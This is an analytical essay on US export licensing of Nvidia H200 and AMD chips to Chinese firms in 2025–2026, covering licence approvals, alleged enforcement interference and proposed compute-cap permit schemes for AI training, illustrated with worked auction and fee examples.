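### The H200 rule and the tightening that followed

In December 2025 President Trump decided to allow sales of a much stronger Nvidia chip, the H200, to approved Chinese buyers. AMD could sell its equivalent, the MI325X. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* says the decision came after intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Within days, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department for the evidence behind the decision. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker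 demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* says he was responding to reports that it rested partly on progress by the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. Moolenaar argued that this progress came from a chip Huawei had obtained illegally through shell companies.

BIS published the rule for these sales in January 2026. Officials had previously applied a presumption of denial, refusing applications unless they had a strong reason to approve them. Under the new rule, they would consider each H200 application on its merits if the seller could show that it met three conditions, listed in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026). The exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, the Chinese buyer had to have compliance procedures such as screening its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to have tested the product.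 The rule also capped each chip's sales to China at half of its US sales.

The government's share rose to 25 per cent, which it collected through a tariff, according to Dhar in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military*. The chips are assembled in Taiwan but had to travel to China through the United States, where the government could tax their value and perform a security check. A tariff on imports avoids the ban on taxing exports, at least in form.

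The government tightened its controls again in November 2026, with rules announced on the 16th that took effect on the 19th. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* describes two routes that the rules closed. Chinese companies had been designing advanced chips and paying foreign manufacturers such as Samsung and TSMC to make them, and the companies involved could decide for themselves whether an order needed a licence. Any such chip above a performance threshold now needs one. Chinese companies had also been renting advanced chips in data centres abroad, which the rules now restrict. Samsung and TSMC reportedly halted some shipments while they waited for licences, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

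Stricter rules of this kind give officials more discretion, because more transactions need their permission. The rules also make existing licences more valuable. A Chinese developer that can no longer rent chips in Indonesia should be willing to pay more for chips it can legally import.

Congress may take some of this discretion for itself. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress 30 days to block a particular licence by joint resolution. According to Forkast, a House committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, and it later went into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Related bills would require location tracking for advanced chips and restrict renting them abroad, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. All these bills were still pending in early December.

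### How an application moves through the government

The seller applies for the licence, not the developer that will use the chips. Nvidia, for example, files an application that names the chips, the quantity, the buyer and any other company that will handle or install them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which normally have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If the departments disagree, a committee chaired by Commerce decides. A department that objects to the decision can appeal to more senior officials, then to cabinet secretaries and finally to the president.

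BIS can approve an application, refuse it or return it without action. It probably does the last when the seller has left out required information or asks for the application back after meeting opposition, according to Mondaq's *BIS Releases Statistics On Export Licenses To Huawei And SMIC*. Outright refusals have been rare, even for companies on the Entity List, the government's trade blacklist. Congress released the figures for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC in 2021, and those for all blacklisted Chinese companies appear in The Straits Times' *US approved 192 licences for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2023):

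| Buyer and period | Applications | Approved | Refused | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, November 2020 to April 2021 | 169 | 113 | 2 | 48 |
| SMIC, November 2020 to April 2021 | 206 | 188 | 1 | 17 |
| Blacklisted Chinese companies, January to March 2022 | 242 | 192 | 19 | 31 |

The Huawei figures leave six applications without an outcome. According to Mondaq, sales to Huawei and SMIC were supposedly subject to a presumption of denial. The Commerce Department defended the 2022 approvals by saying that most covered low-technology goods and that exporters generally submit applications with a good chance of success. If so, high approval rates do not prove that officials were lenient. But a company that read only the published standard would have misjudged its chances of approval.

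Nvidia says the application process for the H200 lasted more than half a year. The company had sold no H200s to China by late February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). People familiar with BIS told Bloomberg that the loss of experienced staff had caused bottlenecks. A BIS spokesperson disputed their account of how the agency was run.

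### What companies asked for and what they got

The government normally keeps licence applications confidential. On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 Act to publish a summary of the applications for China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the Act's history. The summary covers the period from December 2025 to 11 May 2026. The approved totals come from the committee, while Eastland and Ford give the requests of the four named companies:

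| Chinese buyer | Chips approved | Share of the request |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 75,000 | about 8% of about 950,000 |
| Tencent | 150,000 | all |
| Baidu | 43,000 | all |
| BYD | 4,000 | all |
| All buyers | 879,868 | 26% of 3,444,160 |

The figure for Tencent is doubtful. An automated news report, J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), cites an application dated 19 December 2025 in which Nvidia asked to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. Both accounts could be right if Nvidia withdrew that application and filed a smaller one, but the total of 3.4 million would then count some of the same demand twice.

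The Pentagon keeps a list of companies it accuses of aiding China's military. All four of these buyers are now on it, but only Tencent was formally listed when BIS approved the sales. The Pentagon added the other three in February 2026, withdrew that version of the list, and added them again in June. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, found it "astonishing" that the four had received more than 30 per cent of the approved chips, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. He doubted that Commerce had done a serious security review.

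Tencent received twice as many chips as Alibaba, though it should have done worse if BIS had treated the list as a measure of risk. Officials may have had a good reason, such as classified information or a better plan for preventing resale, but the summary gives none. Commerce says that several departments deliberate over each decision.

### Whether partial approval inflates requests

Companies that expect officials to cut their requests have a reason to ask for more chips than they want. Suppose officials will allow 250,000 chips in total, five buyers each want 100,000, and officials reduce every request by the same proportion. If all five request what they want, each gets 50,000. A buyer that requests 200,000 while the others still request 100,000 gets about 83,000. If all five double their requests, each gets 50,000 again, and officials no longer know how many chips each buyer wants.

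Krueger's traders behaved similarly when officials divided import licences in proportion to applications. Exaggerating a request costs much less than building a factory to win a licence, so this kind of competition wastes few resources. But it distorts the information officials need to choose between buyers.

Alibaba may have exaggerated its demand in this way when it requested about 950,000 chips, but it is one of the world's largest cloud companies and may have wanted that many. The full approvals for Baidu and BYD suggest that some buyers asked only for what they expected to get.

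The approved quantities also look more like the result of a flat ceiling than of a proportional cut. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) lists six approvals for about 75,000 chips each. Alibaba got one for Nvidia chips, and the ride-hailing company Didi got one for AMD chips. Tencent and ByteDance, or their subsidiaries, each got one for Nvidia chips and one for AMD chips. A limit of 75,000 chips from each seller to each buyer would explain, without favouritism, why BIS cut Alibaba's request so heavily and approved Baidu's and BYD's in full. No official appears to have announced such a limit, although Nvidia says the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes" (The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*).

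Under a flat ceiling, a buyer that asks for 950,000 chips gets no more than one that asks for 75,000. A buyer that wants more chips would do better to find a second seller or apply again through a subsidiary. Some of the AMD applications named subsidiaries of Tencent and ByteDance, but large companies often buy equipment through subsidiaries for ordinary reasons.

The records are not enough to determine whether companies inflated their requests. A researcher would need the buyers' own investment plans and a history of each request, to see whether buyers asked for more after BIS had cut an earlier application.

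### Permission from Beijing

A Chinese company with an American licence still needed its own government's permission to import the chips. Dhar reports that Beijing was wary of the American terms and eager to promote Chinese chips, so it approved few purchases. *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Beijing let the two companies import 10,000 H200s each in August 2026. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing, too, was deciding case by case, and that most of the chips the United States had licensed for each company had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that most of them had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

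Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October 2026, about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. A 25 per cent share of that $2.4 billion is $600 million. If each chip sold for $30,000, Nvidia sold about 80,000, less than a tenth of the number BIS had licensed by May. Nvidia stopped all H200 shipments to China in November, including licensed ones, and gave no reason.

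Multiplying 879,868 chips by a rent per chip would therefore greatly overstate what the American licences were worth. When two governments must both agree, either can make the other's permission worthless, as Shleifer and Vishny's two officials could. This can happen even if neither government wants a bribe. Washington was worried about China's military, and Beijing wanted customers for its own chipmakers.

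### Relying on the seller's word

Every Nvidia and AMD application stated that there was a low risk of the chips being diverted to someone other than the approved buyer. Many of the Nvidia applications named the companies Maginfra, New Matrix and Aivres as possible installers. New York Times reporters visited the Chinese offices of Maginfra and New Matrix and found them empty. The committee describes the companies as possible fronts for smuggling. Forkast, citing Reuters, names Maginfra among the companies that by July 2026 had permission to receive H200s.

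In April 2026, Nvidia also applied to sell more than 40,000 H200s to a company with ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. American officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 on suspicion of smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia says all its shipments were legal and that it "did not and will not" ship an H200 to the company in the application.

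BIS depends on sellers to know their customers, so lawmakers wanted to know who at Nvidia was responsible for those checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), which gives the Republican majority's account of his testimony on 1 December, says that Huang named the company's general counsel, Tim Teter. The next day, Teter told lawmakers that "it really wasn't him", according to Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, in Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). Mast said Teter knew all the answers, but Moolenaar complained in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026) that Teter could not give straight answers about compliance.

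Nvidia responded by announcing new safeguards. In testimony prepared for a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said the company has a team devoted to keeping its chips from bad actors. He had also told the House committees that he did not deny reports of chip smuggling, whereas in 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion. According to Meeks, Huang did not say specifically that Nvidia's chips were involved (WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026)).

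As in Grossman and Helpman's model, officials can weigh only the harm they know about, and a seller has little reason to look closely at a customer if doing so would lose the sale.

### Influence on the licence terms

Chinese buyers could comment on the conditions for the H200 licences before BIS imposed them, according to the committee's summary of Teter's testimony. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, gave Teter the draft conditions in early 2026. Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu for their views, and the companies sent back edits. At Kessler's request, Teter then joined a call with several government agencies to explain the Chinese companies' position. It is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of the changes. Neither Commerce nor the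 companies immediately responded to requests for comment.

The licence conditions were meant to restrain the buyers, but the buyers commented on them in private, through a company that wanted to sell to them. Agencies often consult the companies that a technical rule will affect, and a condition that no buyer can meet is useless. Only a comparison of the draft and final terms could show whether the exchange corrected mistakes or weakened the safeguards.

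Lawmakers have also asked about Nvidia's reported $25 million donation towards a new White House ballroom. According to Mast, Huang testified that the White House had asked for the donation and that he considered it an honour to contribute. Meeks says the gift came months before the H200 approval.

The timing is consistent with a purchase of influence, but also with other explanations. Trump wanted to increase sales of American AI chips around the world, and Huang had argued openly that keeping Nvidia out of China would give Huawei a protected market. The study of American tariff exemptions could compare thousands of decisions on donors and non-donors, but Trump's decision to allow H200 sales was a single case, so no similar comparison is possible.

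### Stalled investigations

BIS also investigates breaches of its own rules. In the CBS News report *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, four unnamed people with knowledge of BIS's enforcement work claimed that Kessler and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had regularly obstructed investigations of foreign companies suspected of selling chips to China. One of them said that 50 or 60 cases involving Nvidia chips were "macheted down" after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. Investigators began to take their leads to the FBI instead. Lutnick's spokesman called any allegation of interference "completely false", and Nvidia did not respond to CBS.

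Bloomberg reported a similar problem in the Megaspeed case. In 2025 Teter called Kessler to ask whether BIS had been involved when Singapore detained the executive who led Megaspeed. In the following weeks, BIS staff had to start sending every request to Nvidia through Kessler. A BIS spokesperson, replying to wider complaints about secrecy at the agency, said that controlling the flow of information is normal in national security work. According to the committee's summary, Teter also testified that Kessler had permitted him to talk to enforcement officials about the investigation. The officials told him it would be "highly unusual" to share details of an open case.

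The Business Times' *Who watches over Nvidia's chips?* gives Commerce's side, though its own conclusion is critical. Lutnick says he follows the president's policy on chip sales, and the department says it follows the rules when enforcing the law. It reportedly paused its Megaspeed investigation because the Justice Department asked it to, and putting a company on the Entity List during a criminal investigation can warn the target. Commerce added Megaspeed to the list in November 2026, under pressure from Congress. According to the CBS sources, that was its first addition in 18 months.

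The accounts of interference agree with one another, but they come from anonymous people who may have been on the losing side of a policy dispute. The Justice Department took up at least one case that BIS began, charging a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, which he denies. Serious criminal cases go to prosecutors anyway, so the transfer doesn't prove that anyone at Commerce had blocked the case. Lutnick is due to answer senators' questions about the chip sales, according to Scripps News' *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026).

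If the allegations are true, they describe a favour that would not appear in any licence record. A seller can profit as much from an investigation that leads to no action as from an approval. Weak enforcement also makes applying for a licence less attractive, since a buyer that can get smuggled chips has less need of one.

### Where a training licence would differ

Chip licences are meant to protect national security, and some lawmakers want the Bureau of Industry and Security to approve none for China. An approval is a mistake if the chips help China's military, even if the buyer uses them efficiently. Researchers therefore could not measure misallocation as they did for China's clothing quotas, by comparing the productivity of approved and rejected buyers. Much of the evidence on security is also secret.

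Tullock's contest also describes the sellers' position poorly. Nvidia gains from every approval, whichever Chinese company gets the chips, so it has no reason to compete against its own customers' applications. It does better to lobby for a more generous policy, and it has little reason to leave the lobbying to its rivals, because it sells so many of the chips that it would keep most of the benefit.

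Under a compute cap, developers would compete for a fixed total. With export licences, the only overall limit depended on each chip's American sales, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could approve 43,000 chips for Baidu without taking any from Tencent. A fixed cap would probably increase spending on individual applications. It would also give developers a reason to point out faults in their rivals' applications, which might help officials who now hear mainly from sellers and buyers that want approval.

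The evidence on discretion applies better to licensing training runs. Kessler's agency drafts the licence conditions, decides on applications and investigates breaches, and the company with the most to gain could phone him directly. An agency that licensed training runs would deal with only a few developers and might easily end up in the same position.

### Export controls on finished models

Export-control powers can also apply to AI models. Anthropic says restrictions under these powers halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access resumed the next day. One of the two models was apparently Fable, whose launch the government had stopped over cybersecurity.

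Congress had passed no law requiring a licence to release a model, yet officials used existing powers to stop the release. The suspension was short, at eighteen days, but a suspended developer cannot know how long it will have to wait, and its rivals can keep selling to its customers in the meantime. Anthropic has since circulated a draft bill that would let only a federal judge suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request.

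## The cap, the allocation rule and trading of compute permits

At least three proposals for a compute cap appeared in 2026. They differ in what they would cap and how they would hand out the permits. Each leaves some decisions to officials that would be worth a great deal of money to the companies affected.

### Three proposals

Christoph's World Economic Forum article *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes a cap on the total compute that developers may use for "high-stakes" training runs in a given period. Developers would buy permits by the unit of compute and could trade them. The number of permits a developer needed would also depend on a risk multiplier, which would be lower for developers whose safeguards did well in independent evaluations.

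Suppose permits cost $1 billion per 10^26 operations and a developer plans a run of 2 × 10^26. It would pay $1.6 billion if the evaluators set its multiplier at 0.8, and $3 billion if they set it at 1.5. The developer therefore has $1.4 billion at stake in the evaluators' judgement, even though anyone can buy a permit at the market price.

Christoph gives no formula for the multiplier and leaves open which runs count as high-stakes. A developer that persuades the regulator that its run is not high-stakes needs no permits. Generous evaluations would also loosen the cap. If the regulator issues permits for 10 units of compute and the average multiplier is 1, developers can train with 10 units. If the average falls to 0.5, the same permits cover 20 units, and the regulator would have to issue half as many to keep the total at 10.

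The second proposal is part of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario from July 2026 in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote it, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes its plan for permits. Countries would cap their production of compute and robots, auction permits to build them, and let buyers trade the permits freely. The public would receive the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend".

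Selling permits to the highest bidder gives officials little say over who gets them, but officials would still have a say over who gets the chips. Under the plan, chipmakers may sell only to licensed customers, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, adds in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) that a customer would need further permission to resell its chips. A company could therefore trade permits freely but would still need an official's approval to buy or sell the hardware. The two governments would also have to agree on the cap, each country's share of it, and how capable a model anyone may build.

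Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, mainly want to save energy and help smaller companies compete. Their permits cover only inference, which means running a finished model for customers. They think a cap on training would be unrealistic and would harm research. The government would give company *i* a number of free allowances *A*<sub>i</sub> each year:

$$A_i = O_i \times B \times C_i$$

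Here *O*<sub>i</sub> is the amount of computation the company does, *B* is a benchmark for the power each unit of computation should need, and *C*<sub>i</sub> is an "assistance factor" for that company. A company that does 100 units of computation, with a benchmark of one megawatt per unit and a factor of 1, would receive 100 one-megawatt allowances. If it needs only 0.8 megawatts per unit, it can sell 20 of its allowances.

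Most of the discretion is in the assistance factor. Bornstein and Bedi would let the government raise it to stop a company moving abroad or to reward clean energy, and lower it for burning fossil fuels, breaking the rules the year before, or "monopolistic actions". An inspector can check where a company's electricity comes from, but it is much harder to know whether the company would leave the country, and the company has a strong incentive to say it would. If its allowances are worth $2 billion a year at a factor of 1, each increase of 0.01 is worth another $20 million.

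The formula has another problem. Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would use less compute under their system. In their model, a company that pays *a* to run each operation will perform this many:

$$x = \left(\frac{k}{a}\right)^{\frac{1}{k+1}}$$

The number *k* describes how quickly extra compute improves performance. A permit price of *b* raises the company's cost per operation from *a* to *a* + *b*, so it computes less. If *k* is 1 and permits cost three times as much as running the chips, the company computes half as much as it would if permits were free. The size of its free allowance doesn't affect how much it computes, as in the laboratory markets for permits.

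The proof assumes a fixed allowance, but under the formula the allowance rises with the amount of computation. A company at the benchmark, with a factor of 1, will eventually receive enough new allowances to cover each extra operation. It has a reason to use less electricity per operation, which Bornstein and Bedi also want, but little reason to perform fewer operations. Unless the government sets a separate total, the scheme is closer to a tradable efficiency standard than to a cap.

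### Whether to have a cap

If the danger from AI comes only from careless training runs, a standards-based licence can deal with it, and a cap would add scarcity for no benefit. A cap makes more sense if harm depends on how much training everyone does, or how fast the total grows, because even a very careful developer adds to the total. Plan A is meant to hold AI back until safety research catches up, and to stop either country from outgrowing the other. In a summary of a podcast about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say countries would use compute permits to limit growth to one doubling a year.

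A government could also charge a fee for each training run and let any developer who passes the safety standard pay it. Suppose five developers value a run at $10 billion, $8 billion, $6 billion, $4 billion and $2 billion, and each run does $5 billion of expected harm to other people. At a fee of $5 billion, only the three developers whose runs are worth more than the harm will go ahead. The number of permits is not capped, so developers don't compete for them. Bornstein and Bedi mention a tax on operations as one alternative to their scheme.

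A government setting a fee has to guess how developers will respond. If runs are worth twice as much as it thought, four developers will pay the $5 billion. Under a cap of three, the permit price would rise and the number of runs would stay at three. A cap is therefore safer if one run too many could be disastrous, and a fee is better if the larger worry is blocking useful runs. Companies would lobby over either. With a fee, they would ask for a lower rate or an exemption, and an exemption from a $5 billion fee is as valuable as a free permit.

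### What a permit covers

A permit could cover one training run, a number of operations, or a chip.

Permits for whole runs are easy to understand but would encourage developers to make each run as large as possible. Permits for operations let a small developer buy only what it needs. Christoph points out that cloud companies already record chip use by the hour for billing. Converting hours into operations takes more work, because the number of operations depends on how much of each hour the chip is busy. Operations also differ in precision, so a developer that pays per operation has a reason to use fewer, more precise ones, while one that pays per chip-hour has a reason to use more, less precise ones.

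Chips are the easiest to count because only a few factories make the advanced ones. But the same chip can train a model, serve customers or forecast the weather, so a cap on chips restricts all of these. Chips also last for years, so the world's stock can keep growing even if production stays flat. And if every chip needs one permit regardless of speed, manufacturers will make faster chips.

A cap on specialised chips leaves out ordinary phones and computers. Alexander reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on these devices would take linking 5 to 10 per cent of all those in the world. The largest successful training run on scattered hardware has reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, so the loophole is small for now. Plan A suggests extending cap-and-trade to consumer chips, or redesigning them, if production looks likely to roughly double.

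Splitting runs is a more immediate problem, which Christoph names but does not solve. If runs above 10^26 operations needed permits for the whole run, at $100 million per 10^25 operations, a run of 1.1 × 10^26 would cost $1.1 billion in permits, while one just under the threshold would need none. Few developers would then train a model slightly above the threshold.

The regulator could soften this by charging only for the part above the threshold, so that the run of 1.1 × 10^26 costs $100 million. But a developer that wants 3 × 10^26 operations would still owe $2 billion for a single run and nothing for three runs just under the limit. It might train three parts of a model separately and combine them, or stop a run, declare it finished, and start a "new" one from the result. How well this works depends on how hard the job is to divide, but the developer could spend almost $2 billion on dividing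 it and still save money.

The regulator would do better to count all the compute that went into a model, including the earlier models it was built from, or all the large-scale training one company does in a year. Developers could then split the company instead of the training run, as the traders Krueger described multiplied to collect more import licences. The regulator would have to count affiliates together and decide how to treat a company that trains a model on another model's answers. A scheme that covers only inference also has to distinguish it from training, because developers often train a model on answers it generated itself.

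Christoph would enforce the rules with random audits and escalating penalties. If a developer can save $1 billion by hiding a run and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught by an audit, the penalty has to exceed $10 billion to deter the developer. Frontier runs are few enough that a regulator could audit every one it knows about, so the difficulty is finding the others. Plan A would help because it requires data centres to publish the size of their training runs.

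### Five developers and two permits

The same five developers are labelled A, B, C, D and E in order of how much they value a run, from $10 billion for A down to $2 billion for E. All five have passed the safety check, and the government issues two permits, each good for one run. This example ignores the harm to other people for now.

In a uniform-price auction, all winners pay the same price, here the highest losing bid. Each developer can safely bid what a permit is worth to it, because its own bid does not set the price it pays. If A bid $7 billion instead of $10 billion, it would still pay $6 billion if it won, but it could lose to someone who bid $7.5 billion. So A and B win, and both pay C's bid of $6 billion. Their runs are worth $18 billion in total, of which $12 billion goes to the treasury.

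A lottery gives every developer the same chance. The average value of a run is $6 billion, so two permits produce $12 billion on average if winners cannot resell. If they can, A and B will probably buy the permits from whoever won them, and the total returns to $18 billion minus the cost of trading and delay. The $12 billion that the treasury would have earned then goes to the lottery winners.

Now suppose officials hold a comparative hearing and choose A and B, which is the best choice they could make. The permits would sell for $6 billion each, so the rent at stake is $12 billion. If all the applicants together spend half of that on winning, the net result is again $12 billion:

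| Method | Value of the runs | Spent on competing | Net value | Treasury revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-price auction | $18 billion | Little | About $18 billion | $12 billion |
| Lottery without resale | $12 billion on average | Little | About $12 billion | None |
| Hearing that picks the best two | $18 billion | $6 billion | $12 billion | None |

A hearing in which officials make no mistakes therefore does no better than drawing lots if it uses up half the rent. If the officials make one mistake and choose B and C, the runs are worth $14 billion and the net value falls to $8 billion. The figure of half the rent is an assumption, and a hearing that cost little and had good judges could do nearly as well as the auction. Sharing the permits by data-centre capacity would not avoid the problem, because developers would compete for them by building more capacity.

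The example favours the auction because it assumes that a permit's value to each developer doesn't depend on who else gets one, and that each developer wants only one. In practice, A's run would probably earn more if B had no permit. If A also wanted a second permit, worth $9 billion to it, honest bids would win it both at B's bid of $8 billion each, for a gain of $3 billion. By bidding for only one, A would cut the price to $6 billion and gain $4 billion. B would then get a permit that was worth more to A, and the treasury would collect $12 billion instead of $16 billion. Auctions with a few large buyers tend to have this problem even when nobody colludes.

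### How tight the cap should be

The number of permits affects the public more than the method of allocation does, and a government that sells permits has a financial interest in it. With the same five developers, the results are:

| Permits | Price of each | Treasury revenue | Value of the runs | Value minus $5 billion of harm per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8 billion | $8 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
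| 2 | $6 billion | $12 billion | $18 billion | $8 billion |
| 3 | $4 billion | $12 billion | $24 billion | $9 billion |
| 4 | $2 billion | $8 billion | $28 billion | $8 billion |
| 5 | Nothing | Nothing | $30 billion | $5 billion |

If each run does $5 billion of harm, three permits are best for society. A treasury that cares only about revenue would issue two or three, so it would do little damage. But it would also issue two or three if each run did $1 billion of harm, when all five runs should go ahead, or $9 billion, when only one should. Seeking revenue can therefore make a cap too tight or too loose.

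Paying the money to citizens gives voters the same interest. According to Alexander, the dividend in Plan A rises from $25,000 per person a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Those figures come from a scenario with extraordinary economic growth, but even a much smaller payment would make people care about how many permits the government sells. Equal payments do leave little to lobby over once the rule exists. Christoph would spend auction revenue on audits, evaluations and safety work in countries that lack them. That may be a better use of the money, but somebody would have to choose the recipients.

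A cap can also be too loose to have any effect. Europe issued too many carbon permits at first, and the price collapsed. Christoph is encouraged that regulators later tightened the cap and that the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 per cent, though not only because of the cap. But the tightening took years, and AI changes quickly.

If better algorithms let developers get twice as much from each operation every year, a government has to halve its compute cap annually just to hold capabilities steady. A tight cap may also speed up these improvements. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American export controls pushed the Chinese developer DeepSeek to find methods that needed far less compute. DeepSeek had other reasons to save money, so it is hard to say how much was due to the controls.

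People who worked on Plan A disagree about whether to focus on restricting algorithms or compute. The published version tries to slow progress in algorithms and allows a good deal of new compute. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one contributor preferred to let algorithms improve and restrict the supply of compute much more heavily, which he guessed would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Permits would then be scarcer and more valuable, so companies would fight harder over them.

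A government could publish the cap several years ahead, which would give companies fewer occasions to lobby. But it would almost certainly need to change the cap later. It might instead publish a rule for changing it, such as lowering the cap whenever a standard test shows that models need less compute to reach a given score. Developers would then argue about the test, and they might keep quiet about efficient methods.

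### Safety and the highest bidder

Many people would object to auctioning permission to do something dangerous, since the highest bidder may be a careless one.

The auction could be open only to qualified developers. Suppose B fails the safety check. A and C win the two permits, and each pay D's bid of $4 billion. The runs are together worth $16 billion instead of $18 billion, and revenue falls from $12 billion to $8 billion. The lost revenue is only a transfer, but society loses $2 billion of value when C replaces B. Excluding B is therefore worthwhile if its run would have done at least $2 billion more harm than C's.

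However, the check gives B and its rivals a new decision to try to influence. If B fails, it loses $2 billion, since it would have paid $6 billion for a permit worth $8 billion. A saves $2 billion because the price falls, and C gains $2 billion because it now wins a permit. B's rivals therefore gain $4 billion in total from its failure, twice what B loses. They may pass on genuine evidence that B is dangerous, but they would also profit from exaggerating the danger.

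Excluding C would be even easier, because it was going to lose the auction anyway and so has little reason to appeal. But without its bid, the price falls from $6 billion to $4 billion, and A and B save $2 billion each at the treasury's expense. If a safety office failed C unfairly, the same developers would still win, so an outsider who looked only at the winners would notice nothing.

A minimum price makes these exclusions less profitable. At a minimum of $5 billion, A and B would save only $1 billion each if C failed. But the government has to be careful not to set it too high. If the minimum were $7 billion and B really was unsafe, nobody would buy the second permit.

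A pass-or-fail test is also a crude measure of a risk that comes in degrees. Christoph's multiplier lets a developer gain a little from each improvement in safety, but a rich developer can simply pay the surcharge. If A has a multiplier of 1.5, it needs one and a half times as many permits and can pay at most about $6.7 billion for each run's worth of them. That is still more than C can afford with a multiplier of 1. A multiplier of 2 would bring A down to $5 billion, and C would outbid it. The multiplier therefore has to be large compared with the differences in wealth between developers, but the larger it is, the more a developer gains by influencing the evaluators. It would make sense to exclude the most dangerous applicants and apply multipliers to the rest.

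Bornstein and Bedi also mention the possibility of a deposit that the government returns with interest if a model causes no safety problems for a set period. If the deposit is $5 billion, a careful developer with a 2 per cent chance of an accident expects to lose $0.1 billion, while a careless one with a 40 per cent chance expects to lose $2 billion. The careless developer will bid correspondingly less, and no official has to predict which developers are careless. But this works only if developers assess their risks honestly. A start-up may be unable to tie up $5 billion, and no deposit would cover a catastrophe. Somebody would also have to decide afterwards which incidents counted as safety problems.

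Qualification rules are also weak because applicants can prepare for an evaluation as students prepare for an exam, and a developer may change its training plan once it has the permit. The permit would have to remain conditional on following the plan, so it matters a great deal who runs the evaluations and who checks the evaluators' work.

### Concentration, holding limits and reserved permits

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and Belfield, 2024) warns that poorly designed controls on compute could centralise power. A cap of two permits leaves at most two developers at the frontier, however the government chooses them, but an auction might leave just one. If the second permit is worth $12 billion to A because it keeps B out of the market, A will buy both at $8 billion each and gain $6 billion, more than the $4 billion it could gain by buying one.

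Growiec and colleagues compare Plan A's permits to a tax on compute and robots that pays for a basic income. They think the permits would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because companies have to buy them before they build anything. But even if the revenue were distributed, a small group would still own the industry's machines.

The scenario is more optimistic, and Alexander says it predicts that about ten companies in 2035 will have at least a quarter of the leader's compute, spread over three to six countries. That prediction depends on sharing compute with other countries and forcing companies to publish their algorithms, so it is little evidence of what permit auctions would do by themselves. Alexander also worries that a government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power, such as a ban on training new models for public release, and leave out the parts that spread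 it.

The simplest safeguard is a holding limit. If no developer may have more than one permit, A cannot keep B out. When permits are divisible, a limit of 25 per cent guarantees at least four holders if all the permits are sold. But the limit has to be large enough for a useful run. If one frontier run needs 30 per cent of the year's compute, a 25 per cent limit either prevents such runs or forces developers to work together.

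Companies can get round a holding limit by putting permits in other names. A large developer could finance a start-up, rent it the chips, and take exclusive rights to the finished model. The start-up would hold the permit on paper, much as some winners of the American C block auction had large companies behind them. A regulator would therefore have to check who controls the training run and who may use the model, as well as who owns the shares. It would need judgement to tell such fronts from ordinary finance.

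A government could also reserve permits for smaller developers. If it reserves one of the two permits for D and E, D wins it and pays E's bid of $2 billion. A wins the open permit and pays B's bid of $8 billion. Revenue is $10 billion instead of $12 billion, and the runs are worth $14 billion instead of $18 billion, a loss to society of $4 billion. That loss may be justified if D becomes a serious competitor and customers get lower prices, a benefit that none of the bids reflect.

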